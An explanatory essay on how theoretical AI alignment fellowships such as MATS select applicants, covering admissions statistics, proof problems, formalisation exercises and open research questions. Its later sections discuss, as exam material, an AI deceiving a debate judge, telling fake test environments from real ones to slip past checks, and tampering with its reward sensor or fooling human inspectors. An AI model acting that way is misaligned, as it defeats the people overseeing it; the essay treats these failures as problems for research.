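# Work tests and selection problems for theoretical AI alignment fellowships

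## What applicants to theoretical fellowships are asked to do

A theoretical alignment fellowship is a short, paid research placement in which a newcomer works under an experienced mentor on the mathematics or philosophy of making AI systems safe. Theoretical alignment research uses proof and argument rather than experiments on models. One part is agent foundations, which *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* defines roughly as conceptual and formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. Another is conceptual research, which mainly produces arguments, distinctions or clearer statements of problems.

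MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, called ML Alignment Theory Scholars in 2022) runs a fellowship for both theorists and experimenters. It pays fellows in its winter 2027 cohort $6,400 a month for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, and covers housing, meals and travel. Each fellow joins a stream, which is the set of places that one mentor or team offers under its own research agenda. MATS groups its streams into seven broad tracks, including theory.

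Choosing fellows for theory is hard because there are few quick ways to check theoretical work. A mentor who runs experiments can give a candidate a small experiment and see within hours whether the code ran and whether the conclusion follows from the data. By contrast, a new definition of trust between agents may seem natural for a year before it proves useless. MATS warns on its theory page that results take longer than in empirical work and that it expects many fellows to keep refining theirs after the program ends.

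Publications arrive too late to help mentors much in judging their selection questions. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that 62% of alumni whose last cohort was 6.0 had at least one publication after about two years, compared with 14% of those whose last cohort was 9.0 after about six months. These figures cover all fellows, and if MATS is right about time horizons, theorists' papers take even longer. A mentor may therefore set questions for two or three more cohorts before learning whether the first set helped select good fellows.

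Some theorists also doubt that quick checks are the right standard. One contributor to *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* thinks it is a mistake to demand equally legible feedback for all work, and cites Shannon, Darwin and Faraday, who did open-ended exploration before developing their theories. That may be right about science, but it gives mentors little help with admissions, since all three are people whose exploration succeeded, and mentors have to recognise such people beforehand.

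### How MATS admissions have changed

MATS first took open applications for its summer 2022 program. It asked each mentor for questions that would be enough to pick people the mentor would gladly take on, and applicants answered the questions for every mentor they wanted. Those who passed spent about ten hours a week for four weeks reading and discussing a research agenda, then two weeks on a research sprint. MATS confirmed the eight weeks in Berkeley only after the sprint, so mentors could watch people do research before committing to them. But a commenter on the announcement pointed out that a cautious undergraduate might not apply if the summer could still fall through in July, and suggested two or three shorter sprints under different mentors.

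For the winter cohort of the same year, MATS posted the questions on its website, warned that they were "potentially hard", and judged applicants on their answers and previous research. The mentors included the theorists John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Nate Soares, and some of the questions were themselves research problems.

By autumn 2024, MATS applicants started with a general pre-application. Those who passed it for winter 2024–25 then completed a mentor's own application, sometimes with interviews, according to MATS's *Program Overview*, and the mentor still decided whom to accept. In 2025 MATS told applicants that their answers to mentors' questions and their relevant research experience would count most. That summer it added that its streams followed no standard process.

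MATS's applicant pool grew from 878 for cohort 7.0 to 2,210 for cohort 10.0 (summer 2026), according to its *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment written on MATS's behalf under *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS added some central review in cohort 9.0 and made the review fully central in 10.0.

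The summer 2026 process had three stages. Applicants first described their background and motivation and ticked the tracks that interested them, and a large language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum bar. Language models then scored the remaining applications against written rubrics. Those who survived chose streams, and each stream reviewed its own applicants, invited some to work tests or interviews, and ranked the ones it would take. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these counts:

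| Stage | All applicants | Applicants who ticked theory |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 687 |
| Passed stage one | 1,991 | 600 |
| Reached stage three | 804 | 229 |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | not given |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 75 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 36 |

Anyone who ticked both theory and empirical research counts in both tracks, and the offers listed for the five tracks add up to 186, although MATS made only 126. The 36 people in the theory column ticked theory and received an offer from some stream, possibly an empirical one, so theory streams may well have had fewer than 36 places.

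Streams ranked 33% of the theory applicants who reached stage three and 23% of the empirical ones. But 48% of the ranked theory applicants received an offer, compared with 73% of the ranked empirical applicants. A shortage of theory places would produce this pattern, but the counts alone are not enough to establish that there was one.

MATS also wrote its stage-two scoring formula with empirical applicants in mind. For the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Mathematics was a fifth of technical execution, so a theorist scored this way could have earned at most 7% of the total for mathematical ability. MATS gives no such formula for theory.

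### Which tests theory applicants take

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes two central tests, a coding test and a research-taste test built around a fictional scenario. Research taste means judgment about which questions, hypotheses and next steps are worth pursuing. Both tests were "exclusive to the empirical stream", according to the applicant, who chose both the empirical and the theory track for autumn 2026 and won a place in an OpenAI stream.

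According to MATS, empirical applicants for its next round, in winter 2027, take one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill, while applicants to every other track go straight to choosing streams and answering the streams' questions. Most of these questions call for short responses, but some streams ask for a longer research proposal. Mentors may then add their own interviews and work tests. In the summer 2026 round, too, only empirical streams that had opted in used the research-taste test.

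Theory applicants to MATS take one central test, a 20-minute reasoning test on numerical literacy, probability and spatial reasoning, as part of the first application for winter 2027. That application also asks for two longer written answers. The test may be new, since the applicant's account of the autumn form doesn't mention one. It includes nothing like proving a theorem or finding the right definition, so before making an offer, MATS can judge those abilities only from earlier work, references and the tasks that mentors set.

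### The theory track in 2026

MATS asks for theory applicants who can do independent research, are fluent in formal reasoning (proofs, probability, type theory or something comparable) and write clearly about abstract subjects. Its strong applicants so far include mathematicians, formal philosophers, economic theorists, theoretical physicists and theoretical computer scientists. A record of hard formal work, ideally in writing that a mentor can read, counts for more than background. MATS also wants people who will stay with problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work". Formalisation means turning a vague idea into a precise definition or statement. University exams seldom test this because they usually supply the statement.

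Requirements differ a good deal between streams. Abram Demski, an independent researcher in agent foundations, studies when one agent can justifiably trust another, starting with an agent that must trust itself. MATS's *Abram Demski* lists two essentials, the ability to read and write proofs and some fluency with probability and expected utility theory. Demski would also like applicants to know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation. Less importantly, he would like them to know logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

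Demski describes fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". The multiplication matters when grading a test for such a stream, because applicants with the same average can have very different products. An applicant who scores 5 out of 10 in both skills has a product of 25, while one who scores 9 and 1 has a product of 9. Demski still says that a person with excellent philosophy and almost no mathematics "could be an OK fit", though likely to struggle with proofs, whereas the rule taken literally would reject anyone with no mathematics at all.

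The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, looks for ways to explain neural networks' behaviour from their internal structure. Its mentors include Jacob Hilton, Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte, Mike Winer and Paul Christiano. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, applicants need to know mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate at a leading university, and ARC prefers people who can do productive research "in the absence of formal problem statements". Applicants must also be open to a full-time job at ARC by September 2027, so the fellowship is partly a way to recruit staff.

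A new London stream has nearly the same requirements. MATS says the stream focuses mainly on estimating quantities by reasoning about mechanisms instead of by random sampling, the usual method. Fellows try several problems and should be working almost entirely on one by the third week.

Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, wants fellows to help build a theory of agents as coalitions. MATS's *Richard Ngo* lists clarity of reasoning as the main criterion, and the stream requires no particular qualifications. By contrast, the theory track in May 2026 included a stream on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, and MATS told its applicants that the mentors would look for publications by default. Ngo's approach therefore relies far more on a written task to assess applicants.

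Other theory streams are further from agent foundations. The stream described in MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai* is about the geometry of what neural networks represent, and is open to people who are strong in mathematical modelling or machine-learning engineering. The one described in MATS's *Patrick Butlin* is about the conditions under which an AI system would have moral status. Butlin, a philosopher of mind at Eleos AI, looks for people who already have ideas about the subject and want to explore them.

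The descriptions of the Demski, ARC, Ngo and London streams list the traits wanted in applicants but not the application questions. Applicants see the questions when they apply to a stream, whereas in 2022 anyone could read them on the MATS website.

### Four terms for judging a test

A test is reliable to the extent that the same person would get the same score on a retake or from a different grader. If two graders mark 20 proofs as pass or fail and agree on 18, their agreement is 90%. This is weaker evidence of reliability if both graders pass nearly every proof, because they would then often agree by chance.

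Validity is how closely a test's scores correlate with what it is meant to predict. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that among 393 empirical applicants in summer 2026, streams ranked 47% of those with the top grade and 12% of those with the lowest. These figures measure how well the test predicts mentors' choices. The same test could be better or worse at predicting how well fellows later do research.

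Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same people agree, from 1 for identical orders to -1 for exactly reversed ones. With no ties, Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of people and d is the difference between each person's two ranks. If two graders order four applicants identically except for swapping the top two, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Among the empirical applicants, MATS found a rank correlation of 0.030 between the research-taste score and the score from the application materials, which means that MATS could infer almost nothing about one order from the other.

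The research-taste score had an AUC of 0.634 for predicting which applicants would be ranked (95% confidence interval 0.570 to 0.694). This means that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The whole interval is above 0.5, so the test did better than chance, but how much better is uncertain.

### How far to trust the May 2026 analysis

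These numbers, and the counts for summer 2026, come from *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), a collection of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. To plan the autumn 2026 admissions, MATS combined application data from five cohorts with mentors' evaluations of fellows, alumni publications and an alumni survey. The mentors' evaluations stop at cohort 9.0 because the summer 2026 program had just begun.

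The analysis has no named author and is on a separate site from MATS's own. Whoever wrote it had detailed internal records. Remarks such as "Saved to project memory" suggest that an AI coding assistant did some of the work, although none is credited on the front page.

The tables and the conclusions drawn from them do not always match. In the clearest case, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* states that applications explain less than 25% of the variance in mentors' later ratings of fellows, "consistent across cohorts". The table directly above that claim gives 7.7%, 33.9% and 26.4% for three cohorts, so two of the three exceed 25%.

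The broader conclusion, that applications predict performance weakly, probably still holds. The samples were small, between 55 and 67 fellows, and a regression on a small sample tends to overstate how much of the variance its features explain. Among 67 people, seven features unrelated to performance would still appear to explain about 11% of the variance, on average. The true shares are therefore likely to be lower than the reported ones.

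Other slips affect the reading of particular results:

- The account of the admission stages calls stage two the most aggressive filter, since it removed about 60% of those who entered. The streams' own review removed about 76%.
- The same account credits theory applicants with higher pass rates than empirical ones at most stages. Its table has them ahead at one stage out of four.
- The research-taste report states that applicants flagged for cheating with AI "didn't get ranked". Streams ranked 3 of the 24.
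- That report works with 791 empirical applicants at stage three, while the stage counts give 638. Its comparison of people who took the test with people who did not may therefore include applicants from other tracks.
- The report on selection quality puts the share of fellows whom mentors rated at 8 or more out of 10 at around 25–35% and finds no clear improvement. Its table gives 40% for cohort 9.0, the first with some central review and the highest of the four.

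The counts look more reliable than the takeaways. They are mostly consistent with one another, and they fit MATS's public figures where the two overlap. MATS's *Summer 2026* announces 120 fellows, close to the 126 offers in the analysis. MATS also tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them, which is consistent with the analysis's 5.7% for summer 2026. Neither page mentions the analysis or gives evidence for or against its findings about what predicts a good fellow.

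## Setting mathematical problems and formalisation exercises

Mentors who need fellows to prove theorems can test applicants by asking them to prove some. Vanessa Kosoy did this for the agent foundations stream she ran in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort. Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to develop a mathematical theory of roughly rational agents with limited computing power. Much of it builds on learning theory, the mathematics of how well an agent can do when it must learn from experience.

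### Kosoy's problem set

According to MATS's *Agent Foundations*, the stream's page as of May 2024, Kosoy's ideal applicants had done mathematical research, which she took to include proving difficult original theorems, making vague problem descriptions rigorous, and searching the literature for earlier work. They also knew the theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis, and could write in a "crisp, academic style". Knowledge of seven other fields, including control theory and category theory, was a bonus.

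For the page's one selection question, applicants answer "these mathematical problems", which are linked but not printed there. The best evidence of what the problems were like is a reader's comment on *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, Kosoy's announcement of the stream. After applications closed, the reader wrote that questions 1 and 3 seemed open to "some tedious proofs" that would teach nothing general, and that question 2 suggested no method. The reader asked for a short overview of the intended approaches and wondered what knowledge or skill the questions tested. LessWrong's *SERI MATS*, an index of posts about the program, dates the announcement to 31 October 2023 and lists only this one comment. Kosoy had not replied there by July 2026.

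A proof can be tedious because the solver has missed the idea that makes it short. If Kosoy chose questions 1 and 3 for that reason, they test a useful skill, since theorists spend much of their time looking for the idea behind a calculation. But some problems are tedious however one approaches them, and solving those mostly shows patience. An applicant who can't tell which kind of problem they have won't know whether to hand in the long proof or spend another evening looking for a better one. Mentors can prevent this by stating in the instructions either that any correct proof gets full marks or that a more general argument gets extra. They can also publish solutions after the deadline, though they then need new problems for the next cohort.

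Problems of this kind would also test the abilities on Kosoy's list unevenly. When a mentor supplies a statement they know is true, applicants can show that they can prove something new to them. They don't have to make a vague idea rigorous, because the mentor has already done so, and searching the literature helps only if the problem is close to published work.

Yet making ideas rigorous is much of what Kosoy's fellows do. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, expected a typical project to take an existing idea and explain it in more detail or more rigorously than anyone had before, possibly with proofs of some basic results. She compared the complexity of these projects to that of her earlier MATS scholars' projects. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, for example, is a MATS scholar's expanded and more accessible version of Kosoy's draft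 about a learning algorithm for repeated games. A test closer to this work would have applicants read a paragraph from such a draft, write a precise definition and prove one consequence.

The 2025 post was about a summer programme with two to four places that Kosoy hoped to run herself. She planned to send applicants several mathematical problems in early April and accept solutions until 1 May, so early applicants would have had about four weeks. The typical applicant would be a PhD student or postdoc, and all applicants needed to have already proved non-trivial original theorems.

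One reader asked to see the list of projects before deciding whether to apply, because applying took a lot of time, and Kosoy added some examples. She also wrote that interest had been modest and asked what had held people back. The only person who answered had put off deciding until after a course on learning theory, which is not evidence that the test deterred anyone. Kosoy then cancelled the programme for lack of funding, so there were no fellows whose research could be compared with their test scores.

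Kosoy has also asked for original theorems directly. In September 2022 ALTER, a nonprofit on whose board she later sat, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to her agenda before October 2023, and said it would consider winners for a research job. An entry needed either a relevant new theorem that was difficult to prove or a "novel unexpected mathematical definition" with an array of natural properties. Four judges would each give up to 4 points, and a winner needed 12 of the 16. Kosoy's main reason for the prize was hiring, and she thought it would help find people who could work with little guidance.

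ALTER's contest received one entry, which fell short. A contest like this might find someone who can already do the research, but a fellowship mostly admits people who are still learning how. ALTER's criterion for definitions is more useful to a fellowship mentor than the contest, because it covers what follows from a definition as well as whether the definition is precise.

### Wentworth's formalisation exercises

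In the 2022 training program for his winter stream, John Wentworth set exercises that started from vague ideas. Participants met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour, and spent the fourth week on theory. One participant describes the exercises in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*.

For the first theory exercise, participants read a post by Andrew Critch, another MATS mentor, which argued that utility theory lacks a concept of boundaries. Groups of two or three then had about ten minutes to define a boundary mathematically. Their definition had to be precise, assume as little as possible and serve Critch's purposes for the concept. Everyone then examined one group's definition for mistakes or ways to make it more precise. Because it relied on power or control, they went on to define that too. They also discussed what would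 go wrong if someone relied heavily on the group's definition. The participant found the exercise fun and quite tractable, though nobody thought they had found the right definition.

Three days later, participants had to turn an intuitive claim into a mathematical conjecture and prove it. This went less well, as the participant couldn't quickly think of a suitable claim and used one that "didn't really make sense". In a comment on the account, the organiser (apparently Wentworth) took the blame, saying the instructions should have stressed much more that a conjecture usually assumes some properties and derives others. Many participants had made a concept precise without claiming anything about it.

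Boundaries illustrate the difference between a definition and a claim. Suppose an applicant defines a set of variables B as a boundary between an inside X and an outside Z if someone who knows B can learn nothing more about X from Z. One claim that follows is that an outside observer can't learn more about the inside than the boundary reveals. In symbols, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;B), where I(X;Z) is the amount of information that Z carries about X. The proof is that B and Z together carry no more information about X than B does alone, by the definition, and no less than Z does alone. This is a known result, the data processing inequality, so the applicant would get no credit for originality. But the mentor would see that the definition has consequences and that the applicant thought to look for them.

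In *MATS Models*, Wentworth explains the reasoning behind an earlier version of the exercises, from summer 2022. There are exponentially many possible theories and only a tiny fraction are true or useful, so researchers need a lot of information to find one that is. They get it from experiments and use theory to decide where to look. The hard step in theoretical work is usually developing a vague intuition and making it precise enough to turn an intuitive argument into a proof. Wentworth credits Nate Soares with the claim that at most two people can do this together, and that the second should only help. Because vague ideas are fragile, the helper asks for examples and repeats the idea back but doesn't steer or add ideas.

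The conjecture exercise follows this model, and Wentworth illustrates its steps with a party. To get ten people into one room on a particular night, when they could be doing many other things, the host must put the same time and place on every invitation. More generally, a system that steers part of the world into a small set of outcomes needs its actions to "point in the same direction". The theorist then has to decide what kind of mathematical object each part of that sentence is and state the claim in terms of those objects. As a check, the theorist imagines the party changing in every way the mathematics allows. If the formal statement allows changes that could not happen to the party, or rules out changes that could, it does not yet match the intuition.

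Wentworth finds theory skills harder to recognise in recruits than experimental or writing skills, especially because aspiring theorists usually explain things badly. The grader of any written formalisation test may therefore mistake a poor explanation for a poor idea. A helper who asks for concrete examples could help the candidate make the idea clear, but then the score would partly depend on who was helping.

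All of these were training exercises, not admission tests. For the winter cohort, MATS had a separate application with written selection questions, due on 24 October, before the training began. The exercises would make poor admission tests if used unchanged. Participants worked together, so a mentor reading the result couldn't tell who had contributed what. The organiser also conceded in a comment that many exercises needed more time. An earlier group, selected differently, turned out to need very different things from the conjecture exercise, so a low score might only mean that the instructions suited someone else. Nobody has shown that people who do well at the exercises become good researchers. Participants reported getting a lot out of them, but Wentworth didn't know whether they taught lasting skills.

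Still, the exercises are short and resemble the work, and a mentor could adapt them. Each applicant, working alone, would receive an informal concept with two or three examples and write a definition, a claim that follows from it, a proof of the claim and a case in which the definition gives the wrong answer. Asking explicitly for the claim should prevent the failure that spoiled the conjecture exercise. Wentworth also recommends trying to solve famous problems outright, which is harder to adapt. He has spent at least a month on each of several, including the Collatz conjecture and fast integer factorisation. That may be good practice, but every applicant would fail it as an admission test.

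### ARC's puzzles

ARC uses self-contained problems as one stage in hiring its own researchers. In its early 2022 round, it held interviews of one to two hours, followed by a paid, day-long work sample. By 2023, it was starting with a three-hour take-home test of "math and computer science puzzles", followed by a half-hour non-technical call and a day on site. In 2025, ARC described the same sequence for applicants with a theoretical background. The hiring notices don't include any of the puzzles.

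In the comments on *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, ARC said its questions were generally easier than olympiad problems and accessible to graduates with a relevant background. It was ultimately interested in research ability rather than skill at solving self-contained problems under time pressure. It therefore also looked at applicants' research records, though it admitted that research ability is "very hard" to assess.

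There is a case for keeping such questions fairly easy. A speaker on Epoch After Hours, a podcast from the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that contest problems require a very constrained set of techniques, whereas research mathematicians can use any. The same speaker thinks professional mathematicians would take longer over many olympiad problems than the best school students, who have about an hour and a half for each. If so, a very hard contest problem could put a trained contestant ahead of a better researcher. With easier problems, a mentor can still screen out people who lack the basic technique, but shouldn't give much weight to the ranking of those near the top.

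ARC gets most of its remaining evidence from working with candidates. According to its current hiring page, most team members first joined as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, so that both sides could check the fit. In 2025 ARC expected to invite only a third to a half of its visitors to join full-time, even though it had already selected them through a test, a call and a day on site. A MATS mentor can't copy this arrangement, because the visit lasts nearly as long as the fellowship.

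### A worked example

The following problem is an illustration, and neither Kosoy, Wentworth nor ARC is known to have set it. It is about traps, which are irreversible changes of state. A theory of how agents can learn despite traps was among the topics eligible for ALTER's prize.

> An agent chooses action A or action B at the first step and can never change its choice. In environment 1, A gives a reward of 1 at every step and B gives 0. In environment 2, the rewards are swapped. The agent does not know which environment it is in. Its loss over T steps is the reward the right choice would have earned minus the agent's expected reward. (a) Prove that, however the agent chooses, its loss is at least T/2 in one of the environments. (b) Give a condition on environments that rules this out, prove that it does, and say what it excludes.

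For part one, let p be the probability that the agent chooses A. It has seen nothing when it chooses, so p is the same in both environments. In environment 1 it expects to earn pT out of a possible T, so its expected loss is (1 − p)T. In environment 2 its expected loss is pT. The losses add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Over 100 steps, an agent with p = 0.7 expects to lose 30 in environment 1 and 70 in environment 2. An agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin has an expected loss of exactly T/2 in both, so nobody can prove a higher bound.

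In a weak answer to part one, an applicant might argue that the agent has no information, so it will be right half the time and lose T/2. This argument covers only an agent that tosses a fair coin. An agent that always chooses A loses nothing in environment 1, and the proof must also cover that agent. Part one mainly tests whether an applicant notices the words "however the agent chooses".

In part two, a weak answer might be that the agent must be able to learn which environment it is in. The agent in the problem already meets this condition, because it can identify its environment from its first reward, but by then it can't act on the knowledge. An applicant who proposes this condition hasn't tested it on the only example available, which is a more serious fault than an algebra mistake.

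A sound answer adds a condition that makes mistakes reversible. Suppose the agent can always return to the original choice within D steps. It tries A and, if the first reward is 0, goes back and chooses B. It loses at most one step's reward for the wrong choice and D for the return, or D + 1 in total. With D = 9, the agent loses at most 10 over 1,000 steps, compared with at least 500 in one of the original environments. The loss per step is at most (D + 1)/T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. A sound answer also includes the limitation that this condition excludes mistakes the agent can't undo, such as destroying itself.

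A strong candidate asks whether the agent needs to be able to undo its mistakes. Suppose A and B stay irreversible, but the agent also has a third action, which gives no reward for one step and reveals which environment it is in. The agent can avoid the trap by taking this action first and then choosing correctly, which loses only 1 in either environment.

This suggests requiring only that the agent has some way of exploring, the same in every environment, after which it knows which environment it is in and can still finish within c of the best possible total, where c doesn't grow with T. An agent that explores in this way and then acts as well as it can loses at most c. The sound answer is the special case in which c is D + 1. This weaker condition excludes environments in which the agent can discover a disaster only by causing it. A very good applicant might add that even this condition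 is stronger than necessary, since an agent for which A is right in both environments doesn't need to find out which one it is in.

The weaker condition seems to be the better answer because it separates finding out where the danger is from being able to recover from it, and it covers a case that the sound answer misses. A grader could object that the condition nearly assumes its own conclusion, and the proof is only one line long, but a good definition also makes proofs short, so the length doesn't settle the matter. Two graders could reasonably disagree here, which is unlikely on part one.

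Part two also lets applicants use earlier work. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which she uses with her MATS scholars, includes a 2005 paper by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour about learning without resets. ALTER's announcement suggests starting from a baseline policy already known to be safe. Applicants who find such work and explain how it relates to the problem show the literature-search ability that Kosoy asked for. If the mentor forbids outside reading, the test can't measure this ability.

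A follow-up question can check whether applicants understand their own proof. Suppose there are N actions and N environments, with a different action right in each. The losses across the environments now add up to (N − 1)T, so at least one loss is (1 − 1/N)T or more, which is 90% of the possible reward when N is 10. If the agent can return within D steps, it can try the actions one after another and loses at most (N − 1)(D + 1). Applicants who understood the case of two actions should derive both bounds quickly, while those who copied the argument may not.

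### What a correct proof leaves open

A correct proof of a suitable problem is good evidence of basic technique and rigour if the applicant, rather than a language model, wrote it. An incorrect proof is harder to interpret. Kosoy's list ranges from topology to the theory of computation, and a strong mathematician could fail a problem in one of these fields because they don't know a standard result. Letting applicants choose among problems from different fields would reduce this risk, but would make their scores harder to compare.

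Beyond a basic level, solving more problems may not predict better research. The closest evidence is on CodeSignal, a coding test, in a mostly empirical MATS applicant pool. Across three cohorts, MATS found that CodeSignal scores predicted admission (AUC 0.70 to 0.78) but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of fellows. Mentors rated only the people who got in, and if most of them had high scores, the scores varied too little to show much correlation. The finding is therefore compatible with a test that screens out people who can't do the work but doesn't distinguish among the rest. Mathematical problems may work the same way for theorists, but the MATS analysis doesn't test this.

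Proof problems also don't test whether applicants can choose what to prove. Demski warns in his stream description on the MATS theory page that someone with great mathematical depth but no philosophy "might struggle to understand what assumptions and theorems are useful/interesting". Part two of the worked example touches on this skill because applicants must say what the condition excludes, but the mentor has already decided that traps are worth studying and which question to ask about them.

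Experienced researchers disagree about such choices too. In the comments on *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, one reader objected that an ARC paper posed open problems without convincing the reader that they were useful or interesting. The reader argued that being open is a poor sign of a problem's worth, since countless random mathematical statements are also open. In the reader's view, a problem is worth solving if, for example, solving it would need new insight or imply other interesting results, or if stating it clears up an earlier confusion. ARC called this a reasonable opinion and agreed that it should explain publicly why its problems matter. An applicant could have solved every puzzle on ARC's take-home test without having a view on what makes a problem worth solving.

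## Setting open research questions that have no known answer

Mentors can also give applicants an unsolved problem and see where they get stuck. Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares did this in October 2022 when choosing fellows for MATS's winter cohort. Soares was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time. Their stream was about "consequentialist cognition", which roughly means thinking that picks actions for their results.

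Hebbar, who developed the problems, called them "basically research questions" and expected good answers to be valuable as research. MIRI would give prizes, probably of around $5,000, for excellent answers. Applicants had to attempt either the first three parts of Problem 1 or all of Problem 2. Problems 3 and 4, on summarising and criticising published work, were optional. Hebbar recommended concentrating on one or two hard questions and leaving the other hard ones blank.

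Most parts of Problem 1 had a suggested length of 200 or 250 words, so a full answer would be roughly 900 to 1,150 words plus a description of the training process. Applicants with more ideas could write as much as they liked. Hebbar wanted applicants to answer Problem 2 even if they had found no promising scheme. Those applicants were to write down every difficulty they noticed, the ideas they tried and why those ideas failed, without worrying about polish.

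A list of failed ideas shows a mentor how an applicant searches for an answer, which a polished final answer doesn't. But people competing for a few places have a reason to hide their failures, even when asked to list them. A mentor who copies Hebbar's request should add that failed ideas count towards the grade.

Hebbar's instructions also had practical faults. A file conversion changed the numbering, so the compulsory "#2" appeared as problem 3, and one reader had to ask which problem "#2" was. Six days before the deadline, Hebbar added that anyone using deep learning must specify the architecture and the loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and explain why the system would generalise as claimed. Presumably people had been leaving these out. Mentors could find such gaps by having a colleague attempt the problem first.

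### Problem 1: testing a proposal against arguments for catastrophe

For Problem 1, applicants pick a published proposal for aligning AI and a specific task for the AI to do. They describe the training process in as much concrete detail as they can. Then they choose two or three arguments from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone.

For each argument, applicants explain what it means for their proposal, whether it seems valid and, if so, what exactly will go wrong in training. They also look for loopholes. For one argument, they suggest a repair and say whether it would work. If it wouldn't, they must decide whether further changes might work or whether some obstacle rules out every repair of that kind. In an optional last part, they assess how promising the proposal is overall and, if it is hopeless, identify the broadest class of proposals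 that fail for the same reason.

Suppose an applicant picks debate as the proposal and guarding a diamond as the task. Two copies of a model argue about whether a plan for the vault's doors and traps will keep the diamond safe, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. A grader can already learn something about the applicant from how they describe this setup, because a careless applicant will write that training rewards the truth.

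The applicant then considers Yudkowsky's argument that developers must succeed on their first try with a dangerously capable system, because a failure would kill everyone. Saying that the AI might deceive the judge is a weak answer. It is better to ask how the deception could survive a debate. If one copy of the AI defends a bad plan, the other can win by exposing the flaw. The deception therefore works only if the other copy misses the flaw, keeps quiet about it or can't make the judge understand it. So the first critical try is the first plan whose flaws are too complicated for the judge to follow.

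One published reply to Yudkowsky's argument is that developers can test an AI in fake environments that are practically indistinguishable from the real world, and so catch it before it does harm. The applicant could propose fake vaults in which stealing the diamond looks possible. This works only while the AI can't tell a fake vault from a real one. An applicant who points out this limit has also begun to answer the question about further tinkering, since better fakes will help only until the AI can spot them all.

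The parts of Problem 1 test fairly different abilities. The description of training shows whether applicants know what the proposal actually rewards, and the choice of arguments is a small test of research taste. To look for loopholes, applicants must argue against a conclusion that they, or the mentor, may hold. Their assessment of their own repair shows whether they can give up an idea they have just had. The question about the broadest class of failures is probably the hardest, because applicants need a general result, while the earlier parts cover only one case.

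### Problem 2: maximising diamond

Problem 2 has a longer history at MIRI. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a formula for an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because it is easy to define physically. *Ontology identification problem*, on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained alignment problems, measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. With such a goal, nobody has to define human values, and the huge computer removes any worry about efficiency, so the remaining difficulty is giving a machine any goal about the outside world.

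In Hebbar's version, applicants had to describe a scheme that would maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, assuming they had a computer with unlimited speed and memory. Hebbar wanted detailed pseudocode and concrete descriptions of any equipment, since "verbal descriptions often hide the true difficulty of specifying a component". Applicants also had to imagine that they had run their scheme and it had failed, and explain how.

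The three attempts that follow are illustrations, not answers that anyone is known to have submitted.

**A diamond sensor.** The applicant connects the computer to a sensor that weighs diamond. The computer predicts the sensor's reading for every possible plan and carries out the plan with the highest predicted reading. Suppose the sensor's chamber holds 100 kg and its display goes up to 999,999. Filling the chamber with diamond gives a reading of 100, while tampering with a wire gives 999,999. Because the computer evaluates every plan, it finds the tampering plan and carries it out. A weaker search might have missed that plan, so unlimited computing power makes the result worse.

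An applicant who stops at this point and expects the scheme to work has confused the measurement with the thing measured. Another might find the wire and add a second sensor, then a guard for both, without noticing that the computer will search for plans that defeat those too. This applicant can spot a failure but has not asked what the failures have in common. Machines that tamper with their own rewards are a well-known problem, so getting past the sensor isn't impressive in itself.

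**A learned model of the world.** The applicant now wants to score plans by how much diamond there will be, whatever the sensor shows. The computer learns to predict video and other data from the world, and in doing so builds an internal state, perhaps a billion numbers, that reflects what is going on. The applicant writes a function D that takes this state and returns how much diamond there is.

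The gap in this proposal is easier to see in pseudocode than in prose, because the applicant has to write D, and nobody knows which of the billion numbers have to do with diamond. A natural approach is to learn D from 10,000 rooms in which people have recorded how much diamond there was, but at least two functions fit all the records perfectly. One returns the amount of diamond, and the other returns the amount a person inspecting the room would believe was there. They differ only when people are fooled, and the records don't help with those cases because people would have recorded them wrongly. If the computer learns the function about beliefs, it will choose plans that produce convincing fakes wherever that is easier than producing real diamond.

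An applicant who notices that the person has taken the place of the sensor has found what the two schemes have in common, which is worth more than another patch. The tutorial *Ontology identification* describes the general difficulty as loading a goal into an agent whose representation of the world is likely to change in ways its developers didn't foresee.

The applicant might avoid searching a learned model for diamond by writing the model by hand. The computer would simulate the universe atom by atom from its physical laws and count carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Unlimited computing power makes the simulation possible, but the applicant still has to supply the right laws, and physicists don't have a complete set.

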